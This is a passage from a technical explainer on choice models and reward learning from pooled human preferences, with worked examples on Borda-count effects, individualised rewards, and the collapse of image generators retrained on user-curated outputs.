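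Automated judges seem to combine the attributes differently from people. The overall ratings from both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were related to aesthetics, but Claude's also correlated strongly with the presence of the requested objects, which was only weakly related to the human ratings. GPT-4o's ratings of the attributes were almost unrelated to one another, while people's ratings of anatomy were related to their ratings of artifacts, and their ratings of composition to those of the requested objects. Some of these differences could be noise, since weak or erratic ratings also lower correlations.

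Parthasarathy and colleagues then tested some attributes separately. For anatomy, they rendered 50,000 human figures from a 3D model and bent the joints of half of them into impossible positions. People could easily tell which figures were wrong, but the AI models struggled. An AI judge with this weakness could agree with people on most pairs and still miss a twisted arm that led someone to reject an image.

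## Many choosers with different tastes

Most of the reward functions above pool choices from many people, who don't all like the same images. Even if each person follows the K-way Luce rule exactly, the pooled choices may not.

### Photographs and paintings

Suppose half the users care only for photographs and half only for paintings. If they see one photograph and one painting, half choose each. The generator then adds a second photograph that is as good as the first.

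| | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 | Painting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph lovers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Painting lovers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| All users | 25% | 25% | 50% |

The odds of photograph 1 over the painting fall from 1:1 to 1:2, so the population breaks Luce's choice axiom, even though every user obeys it. A photograph lover picks as if the painting weren't there, as Luce's proviso requires for an option that never wins.

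Near-duplicates can produce the same split for a single chooser, but these two photographs only have to appeal to the same people, even if they look nothing alike.

The tastes don't have to be absolute either. If each user gives their favourite medium a reward only 1 higher than the other, the painting gets 36.6% of the picks when users choose among all three images, compared with 33.3% under the axiom. If the difference is 4, it gets 48.7%. In both cases, one photograph and one painting shown as a pair split the picks 50 to 50, so these pairwise choices would not reveal the problem.

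### Mixed logit

Economists call a population of Luce choosers with different rewards a mixed logit model. If r_h is the reward function of user h, the probability of a pick is

P(x | S) = average over users h of [e^(r_h(x)) / (sum of e^(r_h(y)) over all y in S)].

Each user has a different denominator, so it no longer cancels from the odds between two images as it does for a single user.

McFadden and Kenneth Train proved in 2000 that, under mild conditions, a mixed logit model can approximate any random utility model, including Thurstone's model and nested logit, as closely as one likes. Because mixed logit is so flexible, a good fit is weak evidence of how people choose. In practice, analysts usually assume a particular shape for the distribution of tastes, such as a bell curve.

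A mixture can also produce cycles. Images P, Q and R are best at prompt fidelity, anatomy and style respectively. Suppose users divide equally into three groups, one for each attribute, and always choose the image that scores higher on their group's attribute. Then P beats Q, Q beats R, and R beats P, each in two-thirds of comparisons. Voting theorists call this the Condorcet paradox. If users instead follow Luce's rule, with the scores from 1 to 3 as their rewards, each majority shrinks to 52.7%, but the cycle remains. A cycle in pooled data is therefore no evidence that any individual has cyclic preferences.

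Random utility models limit how strong these cycles can be. Any ranking of the images satisfies at most two of "P above Q", "Q above R" and "R above P", so in a random utility model the three probabilities add up to at most 2. In the earlier example of one person who counts attributes, each probability was 70%, for a total of 2.1, which no mixture of Luce choosers could produce.

Like all random utility models, mixtures obey regularity, so differences in taste can't explain cases where adding a decoy raises another image's share.

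### What one reward stands for

A single reward fitted to everyone's pooled choices describes an imaginary average person. In the photograph example, that person is indifferent between the two media, although no actual user is. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two answers, one preferred by 51% of people and the other by 49%. Always giving the more popular answer leaves 49% of people unhappy every time, while giving each answer in proportion to its popularity leaves everyone unhappy about half the time.

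*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies hidden context, which is anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward function, such as who is choosing. It proves that a Bradley-Terry reward fitted to such choices ranks images by their Borda count, a score used in voting. The Borda count of x is the average of p(x, y) over all images y, where p(x, y) is the overall probability that people choose x over y, and p(x, x) is set to one half. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward function that can assign any number to any image.

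The reason is that, at the best fit, each image's predicted wins match its actual wins:

sum over y of e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + e^r(y)) = sum over y of p(x, y).

The left side is larger for an image with a higher reward, so the right side must be too. Siththaranjan and colleagues also add a small penalty on large rewards, which guarantees a finite answer and doesn't change the order.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last. Across all pairs, red wins 7 comparisons, blue wins 6 and green wins 2, so red gets the highest reward even though three of the five people like blue best. The fitted model predicts that red beats blue about 58% of the time, but blue beats red 60% of the time.

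Blue would win if green, which nobody ranks first, were removed. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) likewise notes that adding similar options can change the Borda winner. A generator that produces many versions of one composition could therefore affect how the fitted reward ranks the other images.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that the Borda count can reward people for misreporting their preferences. If the three people who like blue best falsely claim to prefer green to red, the totals become blue 6, green 5 and red 4, and blue wins.

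The fitted reward also depends on whether people choose from pairs or from the full set. If all five people picked one colour from the full set, the K-way rule would fit the shares of first choices, with blue first at 60%. In the photograph example, a reward fitted to pairs gives all three images equal weight and predicts a third of the picks for each. A reward fitted to picks from all three gives the painting twice the weight of a photograph, and wrongly predicts that the painting wins two-thirds of the time when paired with one.

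### A minority's strong preference

Suppose a prompt asks for a Halloween scene. Image X has a large, realistic spider and image Y has a pumpkin. For 80% of users, X has a reward 1 higher than Y. The other 20% are terrified of spiders, and for them Y has a reward 6 higher than X. Averaged over all users, Y's reward is 0.4 higher than X's, but X wins 58.5% of the comparisons, so the fitted reward puts X ahead by 0.34.

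If the minority only mildly preferred Y, by a reward of 1, X would win 63.9% of the time. The strength of a preference therefore matters only up to a point, because a person's chance of choosing X can't fall below zero. Raising the minority's preference from 6 to 60 would leave X's share at 58.5%. As *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) explains, training that only maximises the fitted reward always produces the option with the highest Borda count, so in this case every picture would have a spider.

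Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a similar case in which a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need it.

They also show that the Borda count amounts to replacing each person's reward for an image with its percentile among all the images, then averaging across people. This limits the influence of extreme preferences, which they note can be good, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

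The fitted order matches the order of average rewards if differences in taste act like independent noise with the same well-behaved distribution for every image. Images of spiders violate this condition because people disagree about them more than about images of pumpkins. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average rewards from anonymous comparisons alone. Even when each comparison is labeled with the person who made it, comparing one person's reward gap of 1 with another's gap of 6 assumes a common scale, which people's picks don't provide.

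### Majorities and single evaluators

Blue beats each of the other colours head to head, so it is a Condorcet winner. Condorcet consistent methods always rank such an option first, but the Borda count doesn't. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that if the pooled choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, the option with the highest reward is the Condorcet winner, so the two can differ only when the choices don't fit the model.

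Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why learning from human preferences works so well in practice when it violates almost all the basic conditions of voting theory. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) summarises their answer as follows. If a single evaluator labels each comparison, the method is Condorcet consistent and agrees with the majority on every pair.

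This makes sense if "majority" means the majority of the labels collected. When each pair has one label, an option that wins all its comparisons has more wins than any other, so it also has the highest Borda count. But the labels may not reflect the population. If a different randomly chosen person from the colour example judges each pair, blue wins both its comparisons only 36% of the time and red wins both of its own 40% of the time. The other 24% of cases are cycles.

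Choices among generated images often nearly meet the condition, because usually only one user sees a given pair. However, a neural network gives similar images similar rewards, so it combines the labels of many people. As a result, its rewards probably again resemble the Borda count.

Real reward functions are also limited in the scores they can assign to images. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) finds that rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features can contradict the majority even when every pair has the same number of comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that they can even rank an option above one that every voter prefers to it. The two options in the proof differ only slightly, so for images the error might only swap two nearly identical pictures. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*,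 Hollender and Kraiczy showed in 2026 that reweighting the Bradley-Terry loss can prevent both failures.

### Lukewarm coffee

Dumoulin and colleagues use the term "annotator misspecification" for cases where the analyst's model of how people choose is wrong. Their first example takes the two-peaked preference distribution from their earlier check and splits it between two simulated people, who compare coffees at temperatures from −10 to 10. One likes iced coffee (−2.5) and the other likes hot coffee (2.5), and both follow the Bradley-Terry model. The first makes 40% of the comparisons and the second makes 60%, but the data don't record who made which.

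A model trained as if all the choices came from one person learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither person likes. The Borda count helps explain why. Suppose each person always chooses the temperature closer to their favourite, and all temperatures are equally likely to appear. The Borda counts are then 0.70 for iced coffee at −2.5, 0.75 for lukewarm coffee at 0, and 0.80 for hot coffee at 2.5. Lukewarm coffee scores almost as well as hot because it beats the many temperatures that are worse for both people. A model that produces each option in proportion to e^r, where r is the reward, will therefore serve lukewarm coffee often, while one that only maximised the reward would serve everyone hot coffee.

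Dumoulin and colleagues then ran a similar experiment with sentences. They trained one language model on sentences of at most 20 tokens and another on sentences of 30 to 50, and used the two as simulated people. One of the two, chosen at random each time, judged each of 32,768 pairs of sentences. A model trained on these choices produced many more medium-length sentences than either of the two did. For comparison, the researchers simulated one person who liked both short and long sentences. A model trained on that person's choices correctly produced one peak for short sentences and another for long ones.

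The problem therefore came from combining two people's choices, not from the two peaks. But the simulated people had almost opposite tastes, and real users may agree much more.

### Giving users their own rewards

Dumoulin and colleagues suggest recording who made each choice, or using information such as age or location if it predicts taste. An identifier helps because it links a person's choices. Photographs and paintings could each get half the choices because half the users always prefer photographs and half always prefer paintings, or because every user is indifferent. If each user compares a photograph with a painting twice, users with absolute tastes choose the same medium both times, while indifferent users do so only half the time.

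If the data don't identify who made each choice, an analyst can try to fit a mixture of several people's preferences. This worked for Dumoulin and colleagues on the two coffee drinkers but failed on the sentences. The analyst must also know the number of groups in advance.

Barreto and colleagues assume that people care about the same features to different degrees. The reward of user h is

r_h(x) = w_h1 × f_1(x) + … + w_hd × f_d(x),

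where f_1 to f_d are features that everyone shares, and the weights belong to the user. A neural network learns the features from choices labelled by rater. For a new user, the features stay fixed and the analyst estimates only the weights, which takes far less data. Photograph and painting lovers fit this model easily, with one feature for each medium.

The benefit can be large when tastes conflict. In the photograph example, a generator that chooses a medium before it knows who the user is satisfies half the users, while one that chooses afterwards can satisfy all of them.

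Barreto and colleagues tested the method mainly on written answers with simulated raters, each of whom liked or disliked 13 properties such as length and the number of adverbs. With ten comparisons from each new user, the method predicted about 70% of their other choices correctly, and it worked well with 30. Reweighting features learned from pooled data did no better than a single reward for everyone. Their theoretical analysis suggests collecting data from many raters, because more comparisons from the same few people can't show how other people's tastes differ.

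Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) learn the features without rater identifiers in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*. They represent each written answer as a list of numbers, subtract the rejected answer's list from the chosen one's, and find the directions in which these differences vary most. Each direction serves as a separate reward, and a small sample of a new user's choices determines how to combine them. The method assumes that the main ways the answers differ are also the main ways people's tastes differ.

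One of these directions predicted choices about humour with 96% accuracy, compared with 69% for a single trained reward. But Luo and colleagues report the best of 100 directions on a test with only slightly more than 80 examples per category. The best of 100 random guessers would get about 64% on such a test. Luck therefore can't explain the whole result, but it may exaggerate the advantage. Another reason for caution is that pooled features failed in Barreto and colleagues' experiment, although the two methods differ.

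Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a distribution of rewards for each option instead of a single number. A wide distribution is a sign that something hidden affects the choices. They tested this on comparisons of chatbot answers, some of which people had judged on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. In one version of their model, the text of the answers explained 89% of the variation in reward for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone, but only 53% when the two were combined. The method can reveal a disagreement, but it doesn't show which people are on each side.

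### Unreliable raters

People can also disagree because some of them aren't paying attention. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, give each rater a quality q between 0 and 1. With probability q, the rater chooses by the Bradley-Terry model, and otherwise guesses:

P(x beats y) = q × v(x) / (v(x) + v(y)) + (1 − q) × 1/2.

The method starts with prior beliefs about the raters' qualities and the choice weights, then estimates both together. Raters whose choices often agree with the estimated ranking get higher quality estimates, and their choices count for more.

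Aczel and colleagues tested it on comparisons of images from 28 generative compression models, which shrink image files and use a generator to fill in the missing detail. Some raters had passed checks of their colour vision, contrast sensitivity and screen. The researchers resampled the raters 10,000 times and counted how often each method's top model matched the top model in a compression contest's official ranking.

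| Raters | Bayesian Bradley-Terry | With rater quality |
|---|---|---|
| Screened | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| Unscreened | 23.6% | 61.4% |
| All | 75.3% | 99.3% |

The improvement is large for unscreened raters, but only for finding the winner. The two methods agreed about equally well with the official order over the whole ranking. Two of the researchers disclose that they worked for Mabyduck, which sells this kind of evaluation and paid for the study.

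The method assumes that everyone who pays attention has the same taste. Suppose 70% of raters prefer photographs by a reward of 2 and 30% prefer paintings by the same amount. An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit puts photographs ahead by 0.63. With enough choices per rater, the quality model would put photographs ahead by about 2 or more and give the painting lovers a quality near zero, as if they chose at random, even though their choices are consistent. This matters less for compression, where raters can presumably judge how well an image preserves the original, than for choosing a favourite castle.

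### Separate noise for each candidate

Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, extend Ferbach and colleagues' model of curation to users with different tastes. They add a random term ε_k to the reward of each candidate x_k and then apply the K-way rule:

P(x_k | S, ε) = e^(r(x_k) + ε_k) / (sum of e^(r(x_j) + ε_j) over all j).

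Ferbach and colleagues use one reward function for everyone, but users' picks are random and follow the K-way Luce rule. Under that rule, users pick A, the best image in the running example, only 47.4% of the time. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless say that earlier work, most explicitly Ferbach and colleagues' paper, typically assumes a uniform, noise-free curator who "deterministically selects the winner". Ferbach and colleagues' model does lack the extra noise term ε_k, but setting every ε_k to zero in Zhao and colleagues' formula gives the same Luce rule, with the same probabilities.

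The new term is meant to cover both a person's inconsistency and differences between people. But Zhao and colleagues draw it independently for each image, so it can't represent a taste that affects several images at once. Someone who loves photographs should give two photographs high rewards, but in this model a high value for one doesn't make a high value for the other more likely. Unless they state otherwise, Zhao and colleagues also use the same noise distribution for every image. Two photographs and a painting with equal rewards then each get a third of the picks, instead of 25% for each photograph and 50% for the painting.

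Their more general version lets the noise distribution depend on the image. If paintings are wonderful half the time and awful the other half, while photographs are always middling, the model can reproduce the 25%, 25% and 50% split. But if the set has two paintings and one photograph, the model gives the paintings 75% of the picks, because each has a separate chance of being wonderful. In the actual population they would still get 50%. To represent such tastes, the model would have to draw one user for each candidate set and apply that user's rewards to all K images, as mixed logit does.

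## How repeated picking changes the image generator

When a company trains its next generator on the images that users picked from the current one, the new generator produces more of the popular kinds, so the next users see more of them among their choices. Ferbach and colleagues work out how this curation changes the generator over many rounds, assuming that every pick follows the K-way Luce rule and that the reward function never changes.

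### The distribution of picked images

Let p(x) be the probability that the current generator produces image x, and suppose it draws the K candidates independently. The pick can be in any of the K positions, and all positions are alike. The probability that the pick is x is therefore K times the probability that the first candidate is x and the user picks it. Writing p′(x) for the distribution of picks, we get

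p′(x) = p(x) × H(x), where

H(x) = K × average of [v(x) / (v(x) + v(x2) + … + v(xK))].

The average is over the other candidates, x2 to xK, drawn from p. Ferbach and colleagues assume unlimited picks and a generator that can represent any distribution, so maximum-likelihood training makes the next generator's distribution exactly p′.

The fraction in brackets lies between 0 and 1, so H(x) lies between 0 and K. An image that makes up 1 in 1,000 of the generator's outputs appears in about K of every 1,000 candidate sets, so its share can grow at most K-fold in one round, even if every user who sees it picks it.

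Suppose the generator makes two equally common kinds of image, with rewards 1 and 0. With K = 2 images per set, a quarter of the sets contain two better images and half contain one of each kind. The user picks the better image from a mixed pair with probability 0.731, so the better kind's share of the picks is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.731 = 0.616. With K = 4, the user picks a better image with probability 0.475, 0.731 or 0.891 if the set contains one, two or three of them. Those sets have probabilities 4/16, 6/16 and 4/16, and another 1/16 of the sets contain only better images, so the better kind's share is 0.678.

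| Better kind's share | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 2 | 0.5 | 0.616 | 0.725 | 0.817 | 0.933 |
| K = 4 | 0.5 | 0.678 | 0.821 | 0.911 | 0.981 |
| K without limit | 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.953 | 0.993 |

### Exponential reweighting

The last row has a simple formula. As K grows, the sum of the choice weights in the set approaches K times their average under the current generator, so H(x) approaches v(x) divided by that average. Each round then multiplies every image's probability by e^r(x) and rescales. After t rounds, starting from a generator p₀, the result is

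p_t(x) proportional to p₀(x) × e^(t r(x)).

This distribution also maximises the average reward minus a penalty, with weight β = 1/t, for moving away from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation is based on the same training goal. After ten rounds, β = 0.1, which is weak enough that the generator in the running example produces A almost every time. Ferbach and colleagues call this connection surprising because the retraining uses neither rewards nor rejected images.

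The equivalence is exact only for unlimited K. With four candidates, the odds of the better kind in the example above multiply by 2.11 in the first round and by up to 2.29 once that kind dominates, compared with 2.72 in every round for unlimited K.

Nothing makes the loop stop at the preference distribution p*, either. Under the density reading of the reward, a generator that starts by making every image equally often reaches p* after one round with unlimited K and overshoots it in the next.

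### Why the reward keeps rising

For a single candidate set, we can calculate how much better the pick is than a random candidate. The pick's expected choice weight exceeds the average weight in the set by

(sum of (v(x_i) − v(x_j))² over all pairs in the set) / (K × sum of all K weights).

This is never negative, and it is zero only if all the candidates have the same reward. For A, B, C and D, the average weight is 1.43 and the pick's expected weight is 1.96.

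Ferbach and colleagues average this gain over all possible sets. If r_max is the highest reward the starting generator can reach, then

average of e^r after a round ≥ average before it + ((K − 1) / K) × variance of e^r / e^r_max.

The guaranteed improvement is larger when the images differ more in e^r. In the example with two kinds and K = 4, the lemma guarantees that the average of e^r rises by at least 0.204 in the first round, and it actually rises by 0.306. The average of r rises too, because the share of images above any given reward threshold never falls. Ferbach and colleagues prove this for thresholds near the top, and the same argument works for every threshold.

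The average reward can't rise forever, so the variance of the reward must shrink to zero. If the starting generator has some chance of producing images with the highest reward, the loop converges to producing only those images, in their original proportions to one another. It can't produce a better image that the starting generator had no chance of producing.

### Mixing in reference data

A company can slow this down by adding reference data in every round, such as real photographs or images from the first generator. Let α be the share of reference data, with distribution p_ref. The next generator is then

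p′(x) = α p_ref(x) + (1 − α) p(x) H(x).

Take p_ref as the starting generator too. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r stays above its value in the reference data in every later round. If α is greater than (K − 1)/K, they also limit how far the generator can move away. The proof uses only the fact that H(x) is at most K. If no image is more than M times as common as in the reference data before a round, none is more than α + (1 − α)KM times as common after it. The largest ratio therefore never exceeds

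α / (1 − K(1 − α)).

With K = 4 and α = 0.9, no image becomes more than 1.5 times as common as in the reference data. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference data is therefore at most the logarithm of 1.5, or about 0.41. The condition is stricter for larger sets, requiring more than 75% reference data for a grid of four images and nearly 96% for a draft grid of 24.

A smaller share of reference data can still have a large effect. In the example with two kinds, if the reference data is split evenly between them and α = 2/3, the better kind's share settles at 0.557 for K = 2, 0.583 for K = 4 and 0.601 for unlimited K. Without reference data, it would approach 1 in all three cases.

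### Simulated picks on CIFAR-10

Ferbach and colleagues tried the loop on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as planes, cats and ships. They first trained a generator on its 50,000 training images. In each of ten rounds, the generator made 50,000 images, and a simulation of the K-way rule kept 2,500 for retraining. The reward came from a classifier with 92.39% accuracy, which gives the probability that an image belongs to each class.

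In the first experiment, the reward was 5 times the probability of "plane", and the output collapsed to planes. In the second, it was 15 times the classifier's highest class probability. The class proportions became steadily more unequal, even though this reward didn't target a particular class, because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. The third experiment used the same reward with two-thirds reference data. The proportions stayed roughly even, and the average reward rose before levelling off.

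By a standard measure, generated images moved much further from real ones in the first two experiments. Ferbach and colleagues attribute this mainly to the unequal classes, since precision, which measures how realistic individual images look, rose in all three experiments.

No person picked any of these images. The classifier supplied the reward and the computer applied Luce's rule, so the experiments show the rule's consequences but don't test whether people follow it. They do show that the predicted collapse still happens with imperfect training on a few thousand images. But the researchers also chose how strong the preferences were. With a factor of 5, an image that the classifier is certain shows a plane has 148 times the choice weight of one it is certain shows something else, whereas A has only 7.4 times the weight of D.

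The candidate sets were unusual too, because the generator had no prompts and a set could contain a plane, a cat and a truck. On a service like Midjourney, all the candidates in a set come from the same prompt, so picks within a set can't make planes more common than cats. The risk there is that each prompt ends up producing a single style or composition.

### Picks that follow an opposed reward

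Some users may pick carelessly or even try to spoil the data. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, let a fraction φ of the picks follow another reward function, u(x). For unlimited K, their formula for the next generator implies that the average of e^r changes by

(1 − φ) × variance of e^r / average of e^r + φ × covariance of e^r and e^u / average of e^u.

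The covariance is positive if images with a high e^r tend to have a high e^u, and the average then still rises even though some people use the wrong reward. If the covariance is negative, the second term counteracts the first, and the average is no longer guaranteed to rise. For finite K, Wei and Zhang give bounds built from the same two terms. Their lower bound can be too high when the covariance is positive. For example, if the two rewards are identical, it can exceed the actual rise under the K-way rule.

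A negative covariance doesn't always stop the loop. Suppose the opposed users reverse the rewards in the example with two kinds, giving the better kind −1 and the worse kind 0. The covariance is then negative however many opposed users there are. But with unlimited K, the better kind takes over completely if opposed users make fewer than 26.9% of the picks. Its share settles at 71.6% if they make 40% of the picks, and at 28.4% if they make 60%.

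The covariance also depends on what the generator currently makes, so it can change sign. For example, two groups may agree that blurry castles are bad but disagree about which sharp castles are best. The covariance can then be positive while the generator still makes blurry castles and become negative once it makes only sharp ones.

Wei and Zhang find that adding real data doesn't restore the guarantee when the covariance is negative. Real data can still limit the damage. When 60% of picks are opposed and two-thirds of the data is reference data split 50:50, the better kind settles at 47.9%, slightly below its 50% share in the reference data but far above 28.4%.

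### People with different tastes

Zhao and colleagues extend the loop to people with different tastes by giving each candidate its own noise term. If the noise has the same distribution for every image and there are no reference data, the generator still converges to the highest-reward images.

With reference data, they prove that if α is greater than (K − 1)/K, the generator settles at the same final distribution wherever it starts, a question Ferbach and colleagues had left open. Each round multiplies the total variation distance to that distribution (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) by at most K(1 − α). With K = 4 and α = 0.9, the distance falls by at least 60% per round.

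Whether the loop always settles with less reference data is an open question. For unlimited K, Zhao and colleagues find the final distribution explicitly:

p(x) = α p_ref(x) / (1 − (1 − α) Q(x) / c).

Here Q(x) is the average of e^(reward + noise) for image x, and c is the average of Q over the final distribution. If the highest-Q images have positive probability in the reference data, any α above zero is enough. The condition for finite K probably reflects the method of proof, since it would be odd if very large sets needed almost pure reference data and unlimited ones needed hardly any. In the example with two kinds of image, K = 4 and α = 2/3 fail the condition, but the loop still settles.

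Zhao and colleagues also study the effect of small errors in the reward. Suppose two kinds of image have rewards 1 and 0.99. Without reference data, the generator eventually produces only the first kind, but if the second's reward is raised by 0.02, it eventually produces only the second. Either change would take many rounds. With unlimited K, twenty rounds would move two equally common kinds only from 50:50 to about 55:45. With K = 4 and α = 0.9, an error of at most 0.01 in the rewards never moves the generator by more than 0.002 in total variation distance.

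These results assume that each candidate's noise is independent, so they don't cover lasting tastes that affect several candidates at once. Suppose 60% of users always pick a photograph if there is one, the other 40% always pick a painting if there is one, and each candidate set goes to one user. With K = 2, photographs win 60% of the mixed pairs and eventually make up all of the output. With K = 4, they settle at about 68%.

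When paintings are rare, the fraction of sets that contain one is about K times their share of the output. Since 40% of users always pick the painting, that share multiplies by about 0.4K per round, so it shrinks for K = 2 (a factor of 0.8) and grows for K = 4 (a factor of 1.6). A minority that always picks its favourite kind of image keeps that kind in the output if it makes up more than 1/K of the users. Larger sets therefore protect variety here, although they speed up the collapse when everyone has the same reward function.

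### Generators that train on each other's images

Images from one generator can also end up in another's training data. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two generators that train on real data, each other's output and curated images. It proves that both generators converge if each uses enough real data, then examines whether more curation for one generator raises that generator's average reward after they converge.

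Stronger curation may lower the reward for a caption generator's captions when an image generator responds to them. In one example, two numbers, a and b, describe the caption generator, and the reward for its captions is a. With curation of strength h, each retraining sets (a, b) to the image generator's two numbers plus (h, −h). This shift alone would raise the reward, but the image generator responds to the captions by changing its own numbers to (−9a + 6b)/7 and (6a + 3b)/7. Once neither generator changes any more, a = −0.5h, so the reward falls as h increases.

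However, the two generators would never reach this point. Each time they retrain in turn, part of any deviation from it changes sign and grows by 64%, so the example violates the condition for convergence in Zhang and colleagues' own theorem. The effect is still possible in a loop that converges. If the image generator instead responds with (−a + 3b)/7 and (3a + 5b)/7, deviations shrink to zero and a settles at −h.

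Zhang and colleagues also simulated two interacting models with 24 numbers each. More curation for the first model raised the second's reward when the influence between them was weak and lowered it when the influence was strong. They show that it is sufficient for curation to push the generator in nearly the direction that raises the reward fastest for it to help. The stronger the interaction, the closer the match this condition requires. The K-way rule contributes little to the harm, which comes from how the generators respond to each other.

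### Tastes that follow the generator

People may also come to like what they see often. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) represent an image's features and the users' taste as lists of numbers. The reward increases as the two lists match more closely, and picks follow the K-way rule. After every round, the taste moves a fraction of the way towards the average features of the generator's output.

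If users start with no preference between photographs and paintings and the generator makes 60% photographs, the share stays at 60% as long as their tastes stay fixed. But if their tastes drift toward what they see more often, they start to like photographs slightly more and pick them more often, so the generator makes even more of them. Photographs eventually take over only because they were more common at the start.

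Wei and colleagues show that, without reference data, any single image can be a stable end point if its features differ from those of every other image. They describe this as lock-in by an image with an initial advantage, but their theorem requires a very large advantage. If all images have completely different features, that image must already make up at least 87.5% of the output, and the users' taste must already be close to its features.

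The CIFAR-10 experiment again used a classifier and simulated picks. When the initial taste favoured planes, the share of planes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, and when it favoured cats, cats came to dominate. This is weak evidence about drift, because the taste moved only 1% of the way towards the output in each round, leaving at least 82% of the original taste after 20 rounds. A fixed preference for planes would have produced much the same result.

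With 90% reference data, the classes stayed close to even from both starting points. Wei and colleagues say this is consistent with their theorem that enough reference data lead to one final state, whatever the initial taste. But at the experiment's choice sharpness of 5, the theorem applies only if fewer than one training image in ten billion is curated. A simpler explanation for the close agreement between the two runs is that when nine-tenths of the training data are evenly divided among ten classes, no class can exceed 19% of the data, even if every pick belongs to it.

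The reference data don't have to be evenly divided among classes. Wei and colleagues designed a mixture that kept four classes above 8% each with only 33% reference data. With 50% reference data, divided evenly, all four fell below 8%. The designed mixture cost about 7% more at the prices they assumed, because it contained more images from the expensive classes.

### Which conclusions need Luce's rule

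Several of these results still hold if people don't follow the K-way rule. The table shows what each result requires for a single generator with a fixed way of choosing.

| Conclusion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| No image's share grows more than K-fold in a round | Users pick one of K independent candidates |
| With α above (K − 1)/K, the generator stays near the reference data and settles | The same, with pick probabilities that depend only on the images in the set |
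| The average reward rises, and the best images take over | In every set, better images are likelier picks than worse ones |
| Equally good images keep their relative proportions | Pick probabilities depend only on the rewards in the set |
| The shares 0.616 and 0.678, exponential reweighting, and β = 1/t | The K-way Luce rule |

For the third row, suppose k of the K candidates are above some reward threshold. If each of them is at least as likely to be picked as any candidate below the threshold, the user picks one of the k with probability at least k/K. The share of generated images above the threshold therefore can't fall. If there are finitely many kinds of image, the generator's output converges to the best kind. This argument covers Thurstone's model, users who discard the worst image first, and users who always pick the best.

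Exponential reweighting is much more fragile. The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models make almost the same predictions for pairs but very different ones for very large sets. With Bradley-Terry's Gumbel noise, the better of two equally common kinds gets 73.1% of the picks as K grows without limit. With Thurstone's normal noise, its share approaches 100% in the first round, because the highest of very many utilities almost always belongs to the better kind. The link between t rounds and a penalty of 1/t therefore depends on the upper tail of the noise, which pairwise comparisons barely reveal.

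Near-duplicates can break even the weaker condition that better images are picked more often. Suppose all blue castles look alike, all red castles look alike, and users first choose a colour, preferring blue with probability 0.622. In a set with three blue castles and one red, users pick each blue castle with probability 0.207 and the red one with probability 0.378. With four candidates per set, the generator would settle at about 72% blue and 28% red. Under the K-way rule with the same pairwise preference, it would eventually stop producing red castles.
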